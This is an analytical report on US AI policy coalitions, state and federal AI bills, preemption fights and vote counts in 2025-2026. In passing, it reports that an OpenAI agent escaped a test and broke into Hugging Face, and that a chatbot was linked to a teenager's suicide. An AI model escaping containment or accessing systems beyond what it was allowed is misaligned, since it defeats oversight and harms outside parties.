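| Nearly all of them | No Liability Shield; Developer Liability; Personal Liability | All three |

Eleven of the 33 could go into a bill without much further argument about what they mean. Under Pre-Deployment Safety Testing, for instance, companies would have to test whether a chatbot makes users more likely to think about suicide before releasing it, much as drug makers test a medicine. Under AI Loyalty, a system that does the work of a doctor or lawyer would have the same duties as one, such as disclosing conflicts of interest. A ban on bailouts, part of No Corporate Welfare, would also be easy to write, but a later Congress could repeal it in the same vote that approved a bailout.

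"No Superintelligence Race" isn't in the right-hand column because legislators would first have to define superintelligence. They could use a computing threshold like the one in the Utah bill, but it would cover any large model, including harmless ones.

The unions got the least from the declaration. Neither of the principles about work or prosperity includes notice of layoffs, bargaining over new software or human review of firings, all of which the AFL-CIO has asked for. Unions could argue that Meaningful Human Control, under which people should be able to override AI systems, covers a program that fires warehouse workers. It is unclear whether the other signatories would agree.

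AI ethics groups might also be disappointed. The declaration covers privacy in some detail but leaves out biased hiring software, facial recognition and the environment. It also omits data centers and preemption, although Congress and the states were fighting over both when the institute released it. Fewer people would probably have signed the declaration if it had included them.

Personal Liability comes closest to a bargain between partners. It would make executives criminally liable both for prohibited systems that target children and for systems that cause a catastrophe. Parents and safety advocates would each get what they most want from the same clause, and neither could easily drop the other's half without reopening the negotiation.

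The institute's own polling suggests that the principles are popular, though the reported figures vary. Hardin reports that 83 percent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Nguyen gives 80 percent for the best-supported principle and 69 percent for the least supported, the one against monopolies. The declaration's website, which Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reproduces, also gives 69 percent, but for prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The sample was 1,004 likely voters. Pollsters asked people whether they liked an aim, so the results can't show which aims voters would keep if they had to give some up.

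### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, six months after the declaration, the institute brought nearly 300 people to a hotel ballroom in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists speakers from unions, churches and Hollywood, as well as Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Another speaker was Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, which had declined to take a position on global warming twenty years earlier. The only sitting Republican official Curi names is Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

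The speakers asked for very different laws. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The ban would be permanent, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). That goes further than the 2025 statement, which set two conditions for lifting a prohibition, so someone who signed the statement could oppose the bill without contradicting themselves. Representative Lori Trahan described her bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte as one step in "a long sequence of small correct decisions" and presented it as something everyone could accept.

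Sanders also promoted his proposed pause on data centers and a public fund that would share out the wealth of AI companies. Bannon, who spoke next, told the audience "We're not doomers" and demanded that laboratories expel all Chinese nationals. The New Republic describes an awkward silence during his remarks on China, which came just after Sanders had called for a treaty.

The Republicans with the most power over legislation weren't persuaded. The day before, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored guardrails but companies, not Congress, should police safety, because China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. Warren is a Democrat who already favored strict rules, so her support did little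 to broaden the coalition.

### Positions on six questions

The next table gives the most common position among each group's leading organizations and figures. The evidence is most limited for AI ethics groups, some of which have taken no public position on several of these questions.

| Question | AI safety advocates | AI ethics groups | Unions | Populist right | Tech right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
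| Ban on superintelligence | Many support it; others prefer strict rules | No common position; some call the subject a distraction | A few have signed; hardly any campaign for it | Bannon has signed, but mostly asks for a slower pace | Oppose |
| Mandatory testing | Support | Signatories of the declaration support it for chatbots | Support, mainly for systems used at work | Support, with government approval before release | Oppose; some allies accept voluntary tests |
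| Federal preemption | Oppose it without strong federal rules | Mostly oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Data center limits | Divided | Object to the environmental cost | Divided | Many oppose local projects | Oppose |
| Job protection | Some support union demands | Mostly support | Main demand | Fear job losses, but have no agreed bill | Oppose limits; expect new jobs |
| Protection of children | Support | Mostly support, with concern about surveillance | Teachers' unions support | Main demand of religious allies | No common position |

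Testing looks like the easiest demand for the groups to share. In a single bill, parents could get tests of chatbots for harm to children, safety advocates could get tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, and unions could get tests of the software that employers use to manage people. Republican voters seem unlikely to object. Fortune (2026) reports that 79 percent of them favored government testing of AI models before release in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, although the institute campaigns for testing and chose the question.

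Conservatives would have to concede the most to support such a bill because they fear a regulator under a Democratic president, though narrowly written tests might reassure them. Safety advocates would also face more opposition, because a bill that covered workplace software would draw in employers, including many with no interest in how anyone tests frontier models.

Job protection is harder to combine with the rest. Josh Hawley and Bannon talk about workers losing their jobs to AI, but union demands to protect those jobs, such as bargaining over new technology, would strengthen unions, which many Republicans have fought for decades. Advance notice of layoffs might be a better place to start. Legislators would learn how many jobs AI was replacing, and conservatives wouldn't have to support collective bargaining.

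The groups are most likely to split over federal preemption of state laws. Suppose Congress offered to require strict testing of frontier models in exchange for overriding state laws on chatbots and automated firing. The AI industry would gain safety advocates' support by meeting their main demand, while parents and unions would lose the state laws they had worked for.

Some of those partners have already said how they would react. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was in New Orleans, according to the institute's list, and spoke for parents ahead of the Assembly. She told Curi that parents wouldn't accept a "bad AI law" in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. A federal floor would avoid the problem but wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want.

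China would matter less in a fight over testing than in one over a ban on superintelligence, because Congress could require tests without other countries' agreement, while a lasting ban would need Chinese cooperation. Sanders and Bannon want opposite policies towards China, so safety advocates who make a ban their first demand would have to choose between them fairly soon.

Child protection could also divide the partners, though nobody opposes it in principle. Humans First supported the Florida bill on companion chatbots, but Spitfire News reports that the bill's opponents included people who object to age checks and digital IDs. Many privacy advocates share those objections. The declaration includes both "Child Protection" and "Data Rights and Privacy", with no indication of which takes priority. Legislators could partly avoid the conflict by requiring tests for every chatbot, whatever the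 user's age, so that no company would need to ask for identification.

### Should data center limits be part of the package?

Data centers have drawn more people into local politics than any other part of the AI debate, and local bans won large majorities in November 2026. AI safety advocates could try to use this energy by putting data center limits and rules for AI models into the same campaign or bill, an approach called bundling. A week after the midterms, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that safety advocates were clashing over strategy. The case against bundling is that data center limits may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

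A ban on new data centers wouldn't stop a company from using one it already owns to train a model that reaches the Utah bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose, using round, invented numbers, that the existing data center has 100,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they could reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With half as many chips, the same training would take 58 days. Better training methods could also cut the number of operations needed for a model of the same ability.

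Local bans are weaker still, because developers can build in another county or country. People who object to a data center may also be satisfied by changes that do nothing to restrict AI development. At the time of the Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from electricity costs linked to data centers. A family worried about its bills could reasonably stop campaigning once a law like that passed.

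Supporters of bundling can reply that data center campaigns build more political power than anything else in the movement. Chow and Booth report that nearly 200 activists in Virginia, both Republicans and Democrats, gathered to voice fears about the environmental and social effects of data centers. Safety advocates rarely draw such a mixed crowd. A legislator who has seen colleagues lose their seats over a data center may also take the next AI bill more seriously, whatever it covers.

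They can also argue that slower growth is useful in itself. In the example above, a developer that wanted to train a model with 100 times as many operations would need eight years on its existing chips, so in practice it would have to build more. Delays would give Congress time to write rules and researchers time to study the systems. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of projects that protests had blocked or delayed. That figure includes postponements, though, and a six-month delay in one town may not slow a company with sites in several states.

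The argument about slowing growth is stronger for a national pause than for local bans, but a pause would lose the alliance more support. Republican voters are much less likely than Democrats to favor national limits on building, and even a construction union that has backed rules for AI models, such as the Iron Workers, would have little reason to support a pause.

The argument about power depends on whether people who join a local campaign go on to support rules for frontier AI. Nobody seems to have measured this. Few people in the UMass Poll had connected data centers with distrust of AI, so many campaigners may stop campaigning once the developer withdraws. Organizers could test this by asking residents to sign a second petition after a local vote, this one on AI testing.

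Some Democrats already support both regulating frontier AI developers and limiting data centers. Micah Lasher, who won the Manhattan primary against Alex Bores, co-sponsored New York's law on frontier developers and also supports a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The Greek Courier (2026) distinguishes progressives who might oppose both AI and data centers from Democrats like Bores, who are enthusiastic about the technology but want protection from its worst risks. A candidate in a safe Democratic district can appeal to both kinds of Democrat without losing important supporters, which a Republican senator or an organization that depends on construction unions can't easily do.

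A milder set of demands would divide the groups less. One pledge for candidates in 2026 called for bans on tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use by data centers, but not for a moratorium. Electricians could accept most of that, and so could Republicans who dislike subsidies. It would slow AI down even less than a moratorium would, so safety advocates would be signing it mainly for their partners' sake. They could ask for something in return, such as support for a separate bill on testing.

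## Bills and votes: where cross-party majorities formed and what the next law would need

Since 2025, bipartisan majorities in Congress have voted on AI at least three times, but none of those votes put duties on the companies that build frontier models. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to leave states free to regulate AI. In late 2026 both chambers passed a bill to speed up permits for projects such as data centers.

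### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws into a long bill on taxes and spending, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was in it.

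The moratorium had a better chance of passing because it was in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents can filibuster most other bills, prolonging debate until 60 senators vote to end it. But everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money. A state that wanted a share would have had to refrain from regulating AI.

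Large technology companies and investors lobbied for the moratorium, and David Sacks supported it from the White House. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors, who didn't want Congress to cancel laws their own states had passed. Public Citizen later credited its defeat to Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child-safety groups, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Neither unions nor AI safety groups appear on that list, although both had opposed the moratorium.

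Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee nearly saved the moratorium. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had spent years on a bill to protect children online. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's safety and on people's names and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics pointed out that a company could argue in court that almost any law did. Parents' groups and Bannon's allies attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it a day later. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether.

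Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the clause. Even Cruz voted to remove it, because by then he had lost. The margin therefore overstates how many senators cared about state AI laws. The clause would have survived if all 53 Republicans had supported it, so the outcome depended on the few who had decided to oppose it before the result was clear.

Blocking the moratorium was also easier than passing a law, because it left California free to regulate frontier developers and Tennessee free to protect singers, and no partner had to accept another's demand. For a federal law, they would all have to agree on one text. That text would then have to get through committees, both chambers, a filibuster and the president, while the moratorium's opponents needed only 51 votes on one amendment.

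### From Congress to the states

Republican leaders tried again that November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put a ban on state rules into the must-pass annual defense bill, and Trump urged Republicans to pass it there or in a separate bill. The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state rules to a package of children's online safety bills, hoping to win Democratic votes, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Blackburn had earlier rejected a similar deal, which would have added child-safety protections to a preemption measure.

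Trump bypassed Congress with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. The order set up the task force to sue states and, as Cruz had tried to do, used broadband money to pressure them, threatening to withhold the funds left over after they build their networks. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened another route around Congress by asking for comments on a statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC, Alan Butler's privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast.

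In Colorado, this pressure may have worked without a court victory. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Before any judge had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices to consumers, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new version had lost important safety and testing requirements. Polis had expressed doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already wanted. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill despite a veto request from the technology trade group CCIA.

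The administration also opposed a Republican bill, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah. It would have put its heaviest duties on frontier developers earning at least $500 million a year, requiring them to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users would also have needed a child protection plan if children were likely to use the chatbots. Employees who reported dangers could have sued over retaliation. The bill addressed concerns of both safety advocates and parents, and a House committee approved it without a dissenting vote.

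On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session.

Four months after the letter, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, and won the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. His win is some evidence that regulating AI isn't yet as dangerous for a Republican as a carbon tax was for Bob Inglis. But Fiefia had other things to campaign on, including a law that lets people move their data between social networks, so nobody can say how many votes HB 286 won or lost him. A letter to legislative leaders is also a much weaker signal than a president campaigning against a candidate.

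A week before that primary, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a new proposal in Congress to freeze some state AI laws for three years. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state measures in court. The signatories were about 3 percent of the country's state legislators, so the letter is better evidence of how widely the objection had spread than of how many legislators held it.

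### Federal bills with sponsors from both parties

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors, and for three years it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use them. Two groups of technology companies supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen objected to the freeze on state regulation, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for "productive dialogue".

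The draft also had sections on workers, fraud and education, so it could have grown into the kind of package a broad coalition needs. But a single bill might have gone to eight congressional committees, so the sponsors split it up. In July, 11 of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. Separate bills are easier to get through committees, but they also let members vote against a partner's favorite provision without risking their own.

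The part on dangerous models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
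| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Let a licensed outside body assess its safety work continuously |

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), Rep. Lori Trahan's bill, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Those limits should reassure conservatives who fear a permanent licensing agency.

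The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide would fall far below that threshold, as would a company replacing its bookkeepers with AI. Parents and unions would mainly get a promise that Congress would leave state laws on those subjects alone.

The week the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI helped their case by disclosing that one of its agents had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breach in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan and said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In June, Houchin had talked mainly about avoiding fifty sets of state laws and not falling behind China.

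Other bills take different approaches. The table lists the main ones and the partner that would benefit most from each.

| Bill | Republican | Democrat | What it would do | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | Make developers keep a way to shut systems down, and let Homeland Security order it | Safety advocates |
| American AI Security Act | Mike Lawler | Josh Gottheimer | Require government review of powerful models before release | Safety advocates |
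| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Require advanced models to go through an Energy Department testing program before release | Safety advocates |
| GUARD Act | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Ban AI companions for minors and require age checks | Parents and religious conservatives |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley | Chris Murphy | Make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking | Victims of cyberattacks |
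| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Josh Hawley | Mark Warner | Make employers report layoffs caused by AI | Workers |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Mike Rounds | Mark Warner | Study how Congress could help workers affected by AI | Workers |

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill and the GUARD Act in the autumn of 2025. The testing bill goes further than the FRONTIER Act because a developer that skipped its program couldn't release its model. The GUARD Act would face the same privacy objections as Florida's bill on AI companions.

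The American AI Security Act comes closest to what Humans First asked Trump for. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, which should reassure companies that expect endless delay.

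Congress couldn't simply pass all these bills together, because two of them seem to conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make orders from the commerce secretary the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, while the kill switch bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the kill switch bill's sponsors would also have to close a gap. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests.

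The partisan alternative is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Casar. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its terms. Developers couldn't train models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. An incoming Democratic House could debate the bill, but there are so few signs of Republican support that it is much less likely than the other bills to become law.

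### Ceiling or floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary says the ban is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also have blocked the core of Fiefia's bill, but not state rules protecting minors.

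This was narrower than the June draft, and the change brought in Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft's preemption. The group backed the FRONTIER Act after seven weeks of negotiation. Its support was "critical" to broadening the coalition, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Brad Carson leads, still objected that the preemption would start at once and never expire, while the federal system of outside verification would take years to build. The bill's timetable partly supports this objection. The government would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed. Even if officials licensed a verifier on the day they finished the rules, these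 developers could go without one for about 18 months. During that time, states couldn't impose new audit requirements of their own. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption on each subject until the federal rule on it took effect.

On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan released a new summary that replaced the ceiling with a floor. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, she also planned new duties for companies whose AI systems help build their successors, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, said he would reject a ceiling and was writing his own bill with a floor.

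Obernolte's hesitation is understandable because the floor removes much of what Republicans had gained. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he and Scott Franklin of Florida had presented the bill as a way to get one national standard and avoid a patchwork of state rules. A floor would add a federal rule but leave stricter state rules in place.

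Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, made the industry's case at the Washington panel in December. States may define AI products differently, and some of their rules conflict. One law may require a company to verify users' ages while another restricts the personal information it would need to do so. He said small businesses suffer most and might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard.

That is a fair criticism of some state laws on how businesses use AI, but it has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. Few small businesses will train a model with 10^26 operations, and Franklin himself said the bill focuses on a "handful" of companies. The firms in its top tier have spent at least $10 billion on AI development and can afford lawyers in several states. Schruers has a stronger point about uncertainty. If one state required reports within 24 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident than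 the federal law, the courts might take years to decide whether that state's law was "more protective".

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a chance to pass light rules that address the main public concerns without holding back innovation, since a strict bill would have to survive a veto. A light bill probably does have a better chance of getting Trump's signature. But if it also overrode state laws, the country could end up with fewer rules than it has now. Public Citizen made this objection when it asked Congress for a strong federal floor instead of a moratorium.

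Critics of preemption also doubt that Congress would keep a federal standard up to date. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Carson said state lawmakers had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Butler would let Congress set a common standard if that standard matched the strongest state protections, and leave judges to settle direct conflicts under ordinary law.

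Fiefia has criticized the three-year freeze, but his position leaves room for compromise. He would have the federal government regulate catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Much of HB 286 concerns catastrophic risks, so he might accept a strong federal law that replaced part of his own bill. Unions would need a guarantee that automated firing, which their state bills address, would also be left to the states.

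### Counting the votes

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
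| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Three House races were still undecided in the reported totals. If Democrats won all three, they would need 28 Republicans to override a veto in the House. Each Democrat who voted no would raise that number by one, and some probably would. The permitting bill shows how many Democrats might break with their party on a subject that affects jobs and energy.

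The Senate passed that bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33 on November 20, with 14 Democrats and an independent in favor. The House followed on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). The bill would speed up approvals on federal land for data centers and renewable energy. Voters in Republican and Democratic towns had rejected data centers four weeks before the House vote. Two senators from each party wrote the bill, and an earlier version also required federal regulators to protect households from the cost of data centers' electricity. Many Indigenous and environmental groups opposed it.

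AI safety advocates could learn from the energy bill, which gave supporters of cheap energy, renewable power and data centers each a reason to vote for the whole package. Yet even this majority was too small to override a veto, which would have taken two thirds of those voting, or 64 of 95 senators and 284 of 425 House members. An AI bill that Trump opposed would therefore need more support than this popular energy bill, which he had promised to sign.

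Four Republican senators are plausible supporters. Hawley has sponsored bills on testing, liability, children and layoffs. Katie Britt of Alabama joined him on the GUARD Act, and Rounds wants a commission on AI and jobs. Blackburn stopped the moratorium and spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, but she entered the 2026 race for governor of Tennessee, so supporters can't count on her vote. A bill that protected children and required disclosure of AI layoffs might attract all four, but only Hawley among them has sponsored mandatory testing of frontier models.

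George Whitesides of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House on November 19. It gives Republicans a place to work on the issue with Democrats. The caucus plans to endorse bills and, after a serious incident, to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members and calls the number notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus has eight Republicans among 29 members, according to the list in Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Three of the eight represent Utah, whose legislature received the White House letter.

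Joining a caucus commits a member to very little, but if all eight voted to override a veto and Franklin, Houchin and Lawler, who have sponsored bills on frontier models, joined them, there would be 11 votes. The FRONTIER Act had gained six more co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If all six were Republicans not yet counted, the total would be 17, still 14 short of the 31 needed. Some of these members may not return in January, since their party lost more than 40 seats in the election.

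A bill's sponsors therefore need Trump's signature, or at least his indifference, unless many more Republicans change their minds. This makes preemption the hardest part of the negotiation. Democrats can keep a ceiling on state rules from passing the House. A floor that states could exceed would give the president little of the single national standard he has asked for since November 2025, and Republican senators would have less reason to help end a filibuster.

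One option is for Congress to set a single strict rule for catastrophic risks, phase it in before any state rule lapsed, and leave children, work and consumer protection to the states. Such a law would probably center on disclosure and outside audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported both, according to Saxena. The sponsors would still have to persuade Lieu, who opposes any federal ceiling on state rules, and companies that want relief from state chatbot rules.

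Limits on selling advanced chips to China have better prospects. In November, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding them to the annual defense bill, after reports that the Commerce Department had approved Chinese buyers with ties to blacklisted firms. Bannon and many safety advocates want such limits, for different reasons. But the limits restrict a competitor's access to chips without imposing requirements on American developers, so passing them wouldn't prove that Congress could agree on testing or liability.

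Committee politics may slow federal legislation. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their authority. At the December panel discussion, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. States will probably act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more of them in November. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal standard, which strengthens the bargaining position of the states' defenders.
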